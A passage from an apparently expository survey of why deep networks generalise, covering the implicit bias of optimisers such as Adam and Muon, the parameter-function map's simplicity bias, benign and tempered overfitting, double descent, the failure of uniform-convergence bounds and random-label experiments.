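All these results depend on how the optimiser turns a gradient into a step. *Sign descent* uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. On the example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, it starts from zero, keeps the two weights equal and, if its steps shrink appropriately, ends at (1.67, 1.67). It then predicts 1.67 for the input (2, −1), whereas gradient descent predicts 0.

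Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved corresponding results for linear classifiers. Sign descent maximises the margin when the size of the weights is measured by the largest single weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, does the same if one leaves out the small constant that prevents division by zero. *Spectral descent* maximises the margin when size is measured by the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

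Spectral descent is an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that developers now use to train large language models. It treats the gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so it takes equally large steps for weak and strong patterns. Suppose the only training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent from zero learns diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while spectral descent learns equal weights.

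Practical Muon only approximates this operation, and it first divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these details make practical Muon eventually converge to the same direction as gradient descent on separable data. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division only rescales it by a nearly fixed factor, and the rest of the operation is almost linear for such small inputs. Without the constant, the standard five-step approximation gives the smaller diagonal entry in the example more weight than the larger one, so it matches neither gradient descent nor idealised Muon.

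The theorem describes an end state that a real training run may never reach. Fan and colleagues saw Adam drift towards gradient descent's solution for the same reason, but thought that with the usual tiny constants this would take unrealistically long. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) therefore leaves the constant out and treats Muon in its exact form. It extends the margin results to some nonlinear networks, though not to ordinary ReLU ones. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and again guarantees only that the solution meets necessary conditions for a maximum margin.

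Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied how changing the optimiser affects predictions. In linear networks with small starting weights, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, whereas spectral descent learns them all at the same rate. They also trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, with either SGD or Muon to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. Only the one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it did almost as well as in steps of 2.

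In another task, a linear network had to connect seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted those 14 perfectly. SGD found a rank-four solution that worked for all 49, while spectral descent found one of much higher rank that failed on the unseen pairings.

These tasks have a simple shared structure, which favours an optimiser that learns one pattern at a time. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, adding to each image a pixel whose position revealed the label. SGD did better than Muon on digits without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint, but worse when it was bright, because SGD then concentrated on the pixel as the strongest pattern.

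In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) showed that the structure of the noise in the inputs can determine whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalises better. Each of their 100 training inputs combined a signal shared by its class with a random pattern of its own, and each label had a 45% chance of being wrong. Both optimisers fitted every label after one step. When the random patterns shared a common direction, spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the patterns pointed in many different directions, gradient descent did substantially better than spectral descent. Neither optimiser has the better bias in general, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

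### Measuring the bias in real networks

Vardi describes a proof that, even for a nonlinear network as small as one ReLU unit, training from zero with squared error does not minimise any informative function of the weights other than the loss. It does approximately minimise the norm, because if training reaches zero loss, the norm of its solution is at most twice the smallest that achieves zero loss.

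In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the bias instead of deriving it. They treat the trained weights as a minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty. At that minimum, the gradients of the penalty and the loss must cancel, so they can estimate the penalty's strength from the loss gradient. In the regression example, one step of size 0.1 from zero leads to weights (0.5, 1), where the loss gradient is (−2.5, −5). A penalty of 5 times half the squared norm of the weights has gradient (2.5, 5) there, which cancels the loss gradient. Stopping after one step therefore gives the same weights as training to the end with that penalty. The equivalent strength falls to 1.67 after two steps and 0.71 after three.

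The method recovered this fading effect of early stopping in larger regressions. It also recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to ReLU networks, except where these were very weak or very strong. It worked less well with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, a penalty on the squared norm accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with the estimated penalty in place of dropout did not match the original test performance.

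This way of estimating a penalty also misses the kind of bias that the regression proof describes. The loss gradient is zero at both (1, 2) and (5, 0), so the estimated penalty is zero at both and cannot explain why training from zero reached (1, 2) instead of (5, 0).

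## How many weight settings implement each function

Architectural bias alone could make a training method favour some functions over others, even if the method treated all weight settings equally. Suppose it drew weight settings uniformly at random and kept the first one that fitted the training data. If two functions both fitted the data, and a billion settings computed the first but only one computed the second, the method would select the first a billion times as often.

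### From settings to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term *parameter-function map* for the mapping from each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. If many settings compute one function and few compute another, drawing settings uniformly makes the first function more likely. The probability of drawing a function this way is its volume, the share of weight space that computes it.

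Polynomials have no such redundancy, because every choice of coefficients gives a different curve. If each of the seven coefficients in the spring example had 16 possible values, any particular straight line or wildly swinging curve would correspond to just one of about 268 million settings.

Even a single unit behaves differently. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if x times the first input plus y times the second plus z is positive, and 0 otherwise. The four possible input pairs allow 16 possible functions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated the volumes of three of them, meaning the share of weight settings that implement each one, for x, y and z drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Similar integrals give the other volumes, as well as those for inputs of −1 and 1.

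| Function | Volume of each, inputs 0 and 1 | Volume of each, inputs −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1; always 0 | 13/48 | 4/48 |
| Copy or reverse one input (four functions) | 2/48 | 4/48 |
| OR and its opposite | 2/48 | 3/48 |
| AND and its opposite | 1/48 | 3/48 |
| One particular input on and the other off, and the opposites (four functions) | 2/48 | 3/48 |
| Exactly one input on, and its opposite | 0 | 0 |

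With inputs of 0 and 1, the two constant functions make up an eighth of the listed functions but more than half of the volume. Changing the 0 to −1 cuts their share of the volume to a sixth. So the map from weights to functions favours some functions, but which ones and how strongly can depend on details that look trivial.

### Switching neurons off

Larger networks have a further source of redundancy, because they can contain neurons that do nothing. Take a hidden layer of 100 neurons with 10 inputs and one output, where each weight has 16 possible values, including zero. The network has 1,100 weights of 4 bits each, so there are 2^4400 possible settings.

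Suppose a function needs only two neurons. We can give those two the right weights and set the output weights of the other 98 to zero. The 980 input weights of those 98 neurons then have no effect, so they can take any of 16^980 = 2^3920 combinations of values. At least 2^3920 settings therefore compute this function, which is at least 2^−480 of all possible settings. Suppose another function needs every weight to have one exact value, except that the neurons can be reordered. About 2^525 settings compute it. The two-neuron function has at least 2^3395 times as many.

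Even so, a random setting may be unlikely to compute something simple, because there could be as many as 2^3875 functions of the complicated kind, and together they could fill nearly all of weight space. The simple function's advantage appears only once there are data. Suppose the simple function is the true rule and, to simplify, that every setting outside its 2^3920 has an independent 50% chance of getting each yes-or-no label right. Each training example then eliminates half of those other settings and none of the correct ones. After 480 examples the two groups are about equal in size, and after 500 the correct settings outnumber the others by about a million to one.

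Real wrong functions include some that are nearly right and survive much longer. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a theorem that covers them too. Their learner, "guess and check", draws settings at random until one classifies every training example correctly. If a share p of all settings computes the true function, the learner needs about 1/p guesses on average, or fewer if another function fits first. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn up before it saw any data, so a bound of the Occam type applies. With probability at least 1 − d, its error rate is below e if the number of examples exceeds

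(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/d)) / e.

For the two-neuron function, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes about 3,400 examples. A bound that treats all 2^4400 settings as separate hypotheses requires about 30,500. With 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 100, the two figures rise to about 28,000 and 305,000. The first bound still requires only about a tenth as many examples as the second, but it gets worse as the network grows because each extra neuron requires one more weight to be zero. The theorem therefore explains why a large network need not overfit much, but not why larger networks often do better.

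Extra neurons reduce the share of weight settings that implement a given function. The reduction is larger in deeper networks, because the weights connecting each useful neuron to the useless ones in the layer below must all be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that a separate multiplier on each neuron, similar to one that many practical designs include, removes most of this reduction, because setting that multiplier to zero switches off the whole neuron.

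They also worked out what the theorem would require on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would guarantee 30% error for the image classifier ResNet18, about what such networks achieve, only if a network of the same kind with an eighth of the width and about 241,000 weights could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether that network exists, and ordinary training might not find it even if it does.

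### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The count above relies on weights that are exactly zero. If weights vary continuously, a random weight has no chance of being exactly zero, so the settings counted have no volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for ReLU networks of any depth.

They assume that a small network, with w neurons in each of d layers, closely approximates the true function on every input. They then place approximate copies of it inside a larger network with W neurons in each of D layers. In every layer, w neurons carry out the small network's computation, with weights that may differ slightly from the originals. The connections from those w neurons to the remaining neurons have tiny weights, and a large negative constant is added to each remaining neuron's input. This makes the total negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Since the remaining neurons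 always output zero, their outgoing weights can have any value.

The restricted weights are mainly those that lead from the w carrying neurons to all W neurons in the next layer. There are about wW of them per layer and wWD in total. How tightly each one is restricted depends on the small network's depth, because a slight change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. In the worst case the permitted range shrinks exponentially with d, which multiplies the logarithm of the lost volume by about d. The result is that, with high probability, a setting drawn uniformly from those that fit n examples has an error rate of at most about

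wdWD / n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An error here means that the output differs from the true value by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose w = 5, d = 3, W = 500 and D = 10. Then wdWD is 75,000, while the large network has about 2.5 million weights. Because of the omitted factors, 75,000 examples would not be enough, but the number required grows in proportion to the width W, while the number of weights grows in proportion to W².

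The strength of the bound depends mostly on the assumption that a small network can compute the target. Nobody has to find that network or know its size, because the bound adapts to the smallest one that exists. But if only a network nearly as wide as W can compute the target, the bound is no better than one obtained by counting weights. Like the earlier guarantees, this one requires an assumption about the data, here that they have a simple explanation. The compressible labels that Goldblum and colleagues found offer some support for this assumption, although a short description doesn't guarantee a small network.

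Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change m of the n labels by a limited amount. A random setting that fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, still has an error rate against the true function of at most about W(wD + m)d/n. Their proof adds a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and nothing at the others. This requires the inputs to be spread out enough that the spikes don't reach the clean examples. The construction shows that a fairly small network can fit all the labels while making errors only in a few narrow places, though the randomly drawn network need not contain any spikes.

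If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at roughly W times that fraction. With W = 500 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The result is informative only when fewer than about one in W labels is wrong, so it does not explain how wide networks generalize despite ordinary label noise.

### What random networks compute

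These theorems apply only if the true function has a large volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured which functions do, using a network with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded the function each time. Some functions appeared many times, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10^18 if all were equally likely.

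The probabilities fitted a simple curve on which the tenth most common function appears a tenth as often as the most common one. If that curve extends to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can directly measure only about ten orders of magnitude.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's simplicity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv complexity measure, which is based on the same idea as zip compression. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

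They then estimated the probability that random weights would correctly label 10,000 images, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. If training is like a random draw from the weight settings that fit the training data, this probability also gives an upper limit on the average test error. For a convolutional network sorting handwritten digits into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. The limits rank the tasks correctly.

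### Weakening the bias

Volume correlates with simplicity, but some other property of networks might cause them to generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether the simplicity bias is responsible by changing its strength. They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out for large inputs, and drew the starting weights from a narrow or a wide distribution. Large weights push a deep tanh network into a *chaotic regime*, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

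The networks again had seven yes-or-no inputs, but now had ten layers. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. With the narrow distribution (standard deviation 1), the networks generalised well when the target was simple, but with the wide one (standard deviation 8) they did significantly worse. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit did no better than chance. On very complex targets, all three did badly.

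The chaotic networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that random weights produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. This was not enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The networks with small starting weights came close to this. If the probability instead falls as 2^−0.9K, each function of 120 bits is 2^90 times rarer than one of 20 bits, but there are 2^100 times as many of them, so a random network is about a thousand times more likely to have a complexity of 120 bits than 20.

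In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. The classical warning about capacity therefore held for the unbiased learner, but the extra functions did little harm to the biased network because it rarely learned them.

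On handwritten digits and photographs, larger starting weights and more layers also made test results worse, although those systems were too big for the full calculation. But larger starting weights change the path of gradient descent as well as the volumes, as diagonal linear networks show. Mingard and colleagues answer that volumes alone predicted the main features of what their trained Boolean networks learned. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds that the match between sampled and trained networks depends on the amount of data.

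### Simple for a particular network

Valle Pérez and colleagues related their results to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called this "extremely misleading" because the researchers' measures detect only some of the ways to compress a function. Mingard agreed in the comments that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here.

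The parity of a group of input bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A one-line program can compute parity, but networks often struggle to learn it from examples. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of simpler correlations to build on. With random inputs, knowing all but one of the bits in the group gives no information about the answer. The paper also describes work in which transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that they fail to learn from certain noisy datasets that researchers can construct. In other work it describes, specially designed activation functions make networks favour complex functions.

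The bias towards simplicity is nonetheless common. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists proofs for wide random ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs and similar findings for transformers. But having many parameters doesn't by itself cause this bias. Buzaglo and colleagues give the example of functions described by bit strings of a fixed length, where everything after the first "END" is ignored. Simple functions are common here for the same reason as in the earlier count of programs. If the learner instead draws uniformly from descriptions that stop at "END", and no two describe the same function, every function is equally likely and the bias disappears.

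A function can take up a large volume of weight space and still be wrong. Pakman and colleagues point out that random weights produce the same distribution of functions whatever the target is, but whether a network generalises depends on the target. When the target is complex, an architecture biased towards simple functions favours functions that fit the training examples but are wrong elsewhere.

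A function's volume can even matter more than how well it fits the training data, if the learner isn't forced to fit them. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise, which tends to spend more time in larger regions of weight space. In one limit of this model, the network ends up outputting zero for every input, even if other functions have a much lower loss. Guess and check cannot fail this way, because it rejects any weight setting that gets a training example wrong.

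## When fitting noisy data exactly does no harm

The theorems about random weight settings stop being informative once a fixed share of the labels is wrong. But trained networks can fit many wrong labels and still predict fairly well. Mathematicians have worked out when this happens for linear models.

### How a model absorbs wrong labels

Suppose each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The correct label equals the strong feature, and the weak features are irrelevant. A linear model trains on 100 examples, ten of which have the wrong label. Many weight settings fit all 100 labels, and gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the one with the smallest norm.

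That setting gives the strong feature a weight of about 0.79. For a training example correctly labelled +1, the strong feature supplies 0.79 and the weak features supply 0.21. If the strong feature is +1 but the label is −1, the weak features have to supply −1.79. They can do so because each example has its own random pattern of weak features, and any two patterns have almost nothing in common, so correcting one example hardly affects the others.

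On a new example, the 100 corrections mostly cancel, leaving a random amount of about 0.06. The prediction is therefore close to 0.79 or −0.79, and its sign is almost always right, even though the model reproduces all ten wrong labels. The function has a simple overall shape with a narrow spike at each training example. The model would misclassify a new input only if its weak features were very like those of a mislabelled example. With only 1,000 weak features of the same total variance, the random amount would grow to about 0.2.

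### The theorem for linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm solution predicts almost as well as the best possible linear model. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). In the example, λ₁ is 1 and the other 10,000 are 0.0001 each. Bartlett and colleagues define two *effective ranks* for the directions after the first k:

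r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both ranks measure how many directions share the remaining variance. They are 10,000 if 10,000 directions share it equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

Let n be the number of examples, and let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant. The model estimates weights for the first k* directions in the ordinary way, and the remaining directions absorb the noise. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise in the labels adds an extra squared error of

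noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the effect of the spikes on new inputs, and it shrinks as more weak directions share the noise. If k* is too large a fraction of n, the extra error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

Overfitting is *benign* in this setting if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all approach zero as n grows. The condition on r₀/n keeps the weak features from fitting much of the signal. If the weak features in the example were also +1 or −1, they would fit the correct labels too, and the strong feature would get a weight of only about 0.008.

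| Variances of the directions | k*/n as n grows | Benign? |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1, and n² that share a total of 1 equally | falls like 1/n | yes |
| λ_k = 1/(k ln²(k+1)) | falls like 1/ln n | yes, but slowly |
| λ_k = 1/k² | stays constant | no |

The first row describes the example, where n is 100 and both terms in the formula are 0.01. In the last row, the variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k and the next one is about 1/k², so r_k is about k. This means r_k reaches b·n only when k is about b·n, so k* stays a fixed multiple of n however much data there is.

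With infinitely many directions, the variances have to fall at almost exactly the rate in the second row. Bartlett and colleagues therefore think the typical case is a finite-dimensional space with far more dimensions than examples. Their proof assumes that the inputs' components along the principal directions are independent, which does not hold even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to solutions that minimise other norms. For the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

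### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Real networks usually fall short of this ideal. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their test error behaves as the training set grows without limit. Under benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible level. Under tempered overfitting, it settles at a level that is worse than the best possible but much better than guessing. Under catastrophic overfitting, a classifier ends up no better than guessing, and the squared error of a regression grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour method is tempered, while a polynomial with as many coefficients as readings is catastrophic.

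Mallinar and colleagues studied all three cases in kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. If the feature variances fall like 1/k^α with α above 1, the squared error on new noisy data approaches α times the noise variance, so the 1/k² spectrum doubles the unavoidable error. Variances that fall much faster than any power of k lead to catastrophic overfitting. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched its results.

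They then trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles, with some of the training labels flipped, until the networks fitted every label. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero, at roughly the share of flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, that means about 10% error, which is also what the nearest-neighbour method would get if similar images always shared a true label. Smaller networks did not fully recover even a constant function from noisy labels. Tempered overfitting is thus the usual result for networks trained until they fit noisy labels exactly, at least on the moderately sized datasets that Mallinar and colleagues used.

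These results are consistent with the benign overfitting theorem, because its clearest cases have more dimensions than examples, while Mallinar and colleagues kept the dimension fixed as the data grew. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, on a simple task, two-layer networks can show tempered overfitting in one dimension and benign overfitting in high dimensions.

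A preference for simplicity doesn't make wrong labels harmless either. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies deep networks whose weights can take only two values. Overfitting is tempered both for the smallest network that fits noisy data and for one drawn at random from those that fit. The paper also cites Manoj and Srebro's proof that overfitting is tempered for the shortest program that fits noisy data exactly.

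### Double descent

Fitting noise does the most harm in a model that can only just fit it. Suppose the true output equals the first feature. The training inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the measured outputs are 1.1 and 0.9. A model that uses only the first feature gets the correct weight of 1. A model that uses both features can fit the data exactly only with the weights (1, 1). The second weight is large because it must turn a small difference in the second feature into all of the measurement error. For the new input (1, 1), this model predicts 2 instead of 1.

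Suppose we add a third feature, which is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. Many weight settings now fit both examples exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is about (1, 0.01, 0.1). It predicts 1.11 for the new input (1, 1, 1), so adding the third weight has removed most of the damage from fitting the noise.

The same thing happens on average in larger models. With n = 100 examples and p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the noise adds an average squared error equal to the noise variance times p/(n−p−1) when p is below 99, and times n/(p−n−1) when p is above 101.

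| Number of weights | Error added by noise (noise variance = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

This rise and second fall in test error is called *double descent*. The table omits the error from losing the signal, which grows with p when all features are equally strong. The total error becomes small only if the signal lies mainly in a few strong directions, as the benign overfitting theorem also requires.

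*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes how more data can also do harm. In a model with 200 weights, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the part of the test error due to noise from about 1 to 21, because the model gets closer to having just enough weights to fit every example exactly.

Wilson traces the phenomenon to at least 1989, but Belkin and colleagues made it widely known. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits using random wave-like features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. As more features were added, the error fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined. In two-layer networks trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. Each image has ten outputs to fit, so the threshold for an exact fit is ten times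 the number of images. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed a similar curve.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained ResNet18 networks of different widths for 4,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked around the point where the networks became wide enough to fit nearly all the training labels. To locate the peak more generally, they defined a training procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which it achieves close to zero training error. They conjectured that unusual behaviour occurs when this number is close to the number of training examples.

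Longer training raises a model's effective complexity, so the test error of a single large network can fall, rise and then fall again. For some transformers trained to translate German into English, 18,000 training samples gave worse results than 4,000. Without label noise, the peak in test error flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore doubt that label noise is the fundamental cause, and suggest that it is a proxy for any mismatch between the model and the data.

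### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on large weights can remove most of the peak. In the example with two weights, adding 0.1 times their squared norm to the sum of squared errors changes the solution from (1, 1) to about (0.95, 0.17). The penalty barely affects the first weight, which the data determine strongly, but greatly reduces the second. Early stopping has a similar effect. Twenty steps of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, give about (0.99, 0.04).

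Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of these effects disappear if training stops at the best moment, although one peak remained in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Mallinar and colleagues found that networks stopped early came close to benign behaviour. These networks learned the pattern first, and their test error rose only once they began to fit the noise.

In practice, developers rarely see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and SGD may explain its absence. The models may also be too small, relative to their data, to reach the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion weights, more than many networks trained on it had.

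Extra width also does not guarantee a second descent. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units fitted a set of handwritten digits perfectly but had very large test errors. Changing the learning rate to 0.01 and training for 4,000 passes reduced the test error of a 5,000-unit network.

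### Soft preferences in flexible models

Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks or requires a new theory of generalisation. Wilson explains it by a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out any others. One example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, whereas a hard restriction would allow only straight lines. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, a degree-15 polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

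Wilson also reproduced double descent in a linear model with weakly informative features. A Gaussian process, which can be equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many features, perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 images with altered labels and still made reasonable predictions. Its performance got steadily worse as the share of altered labels increased, which looks more like tempered overfitting than benign overfitting in Bartlett's sense. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, to mean the ability to fit pure noise while generalising on structured data.

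For a formal account, Wilson relies on bounds of the Occam type, in a version that allows training errors. With probability at least 1 − d, the true error rate is at most

training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

As before, P is a hypothesis's weight before the data, and it can be large for compressible hypotheses. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. But a function that reproduces wrong labels needs a longer description. If 10% of 50,000 two-class labels are wrong at random, encoding the errors alone takes about 23,000 bits. Even the sharper Occam bound for functions without training errors can then guarantee only that the error is at most about 33%. A tempered classifier with 10% error on correct labels would disagree with only about 18% of new labels that have the same noise. The bound therefore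 rules out catastrophic overfitting here but considerably overstates the harm.

Wilson opposes the mainstream view that these phenomena call for new theory. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments with random labels drew attention to the puzzle, repeated in 2021 that understanding deep learning "still" requires rethinking generalisation. They had asked for a precise measure by which such enormous networks count as simple, and Wilson offers compressed size as one. That meets their request but does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand how a network's size strengthens the preference for compressible networks.

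*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also notes that no information-theoretic framework has been shown to explain double descent in full generality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the formula for linear models leaves out deep networks' ability to learn their own features. Wilson agrees that this ability largely sets networks apart. For example, a network that estimates which way a face is turned can learn to treat two faces at the same angle as similar even if their pixels differ greatly. A linear model with fixed features cannot change its measure of similarity this way. Flexibility alone does not set networks apart, since even histograms can approximate arbitrary functions, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out.

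Sterkenburg argues that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions, while Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary. The difference is small in practice, because a soft preference of a thousand bits against a hypothesis rules it out until there are about a thousand bits of evidence for it.

### Where uniform convergence fails

The VC-dimension guarantees rest on *uniform convergence*, which means that training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once. These guarantees are useless for the class of all functions a large network can compute. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that guarantees based on uniform convergence can remain useless even when the class includes only the functions that gradient descent reaches.

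In their linear example, each input has a small signal and D coordinates of random noise. After one step of gradient descent on m examples, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct class. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with a typical size of 32√(m/D). If D is 1,024 times m, that typical size is 1, and the classifier is wrong on only about one new example in 30,000.

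Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping its signal and label, changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed dataset was exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and here almost every classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100%, even if it covers only classifiers that predict almost perfectly.

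Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every one. They also evaluated published bounds on networks trained on handwritten digits with a batch size of one. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, while the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds performed better with larger batches.

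These results concern particular examples and bounds that limit the gap in both directions. The 2021 thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* repeats the caveat that uniform convergence may still work if training includes an explicit penalty on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to distributions over weight settings, are also nearly useless in their examples. The successful bounds that Wilson cites are consistent with this because they apply to networks that compress well. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that compression may work by removing the noisy part of the weights.

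Later work kept part of the technique. In 2020, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy applied uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier and separately bounded the difference between the two. In 2021, Koehler and colleagues proved a bound that covers only predictors that fit the training data exactly. This avoids the problem of the reversed dataset, since the classifier doesn't fit that dataset. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the bound requires at least as many dimensions as examples, so it doesn't cover their experiments, in which the dimension stays fixed as the data grow.

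## Training experiments that separate memorising from generalising

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) drew wide attention to the weakness of capacity-based guarantees. The researchers trained several image classifiers on the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10, then replaced every label with one of the ten class names, drawn at random, and trained the same classifiers again. Other researchers have since studied the order in which networks learn, deliberately pushed them into bad solutions, and watched them start to generalise long after they had memorised their training data.

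### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted almost every random label, and training took longer only by a small factor. Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new photographs.

| Network (no explicit regularisation) | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
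|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
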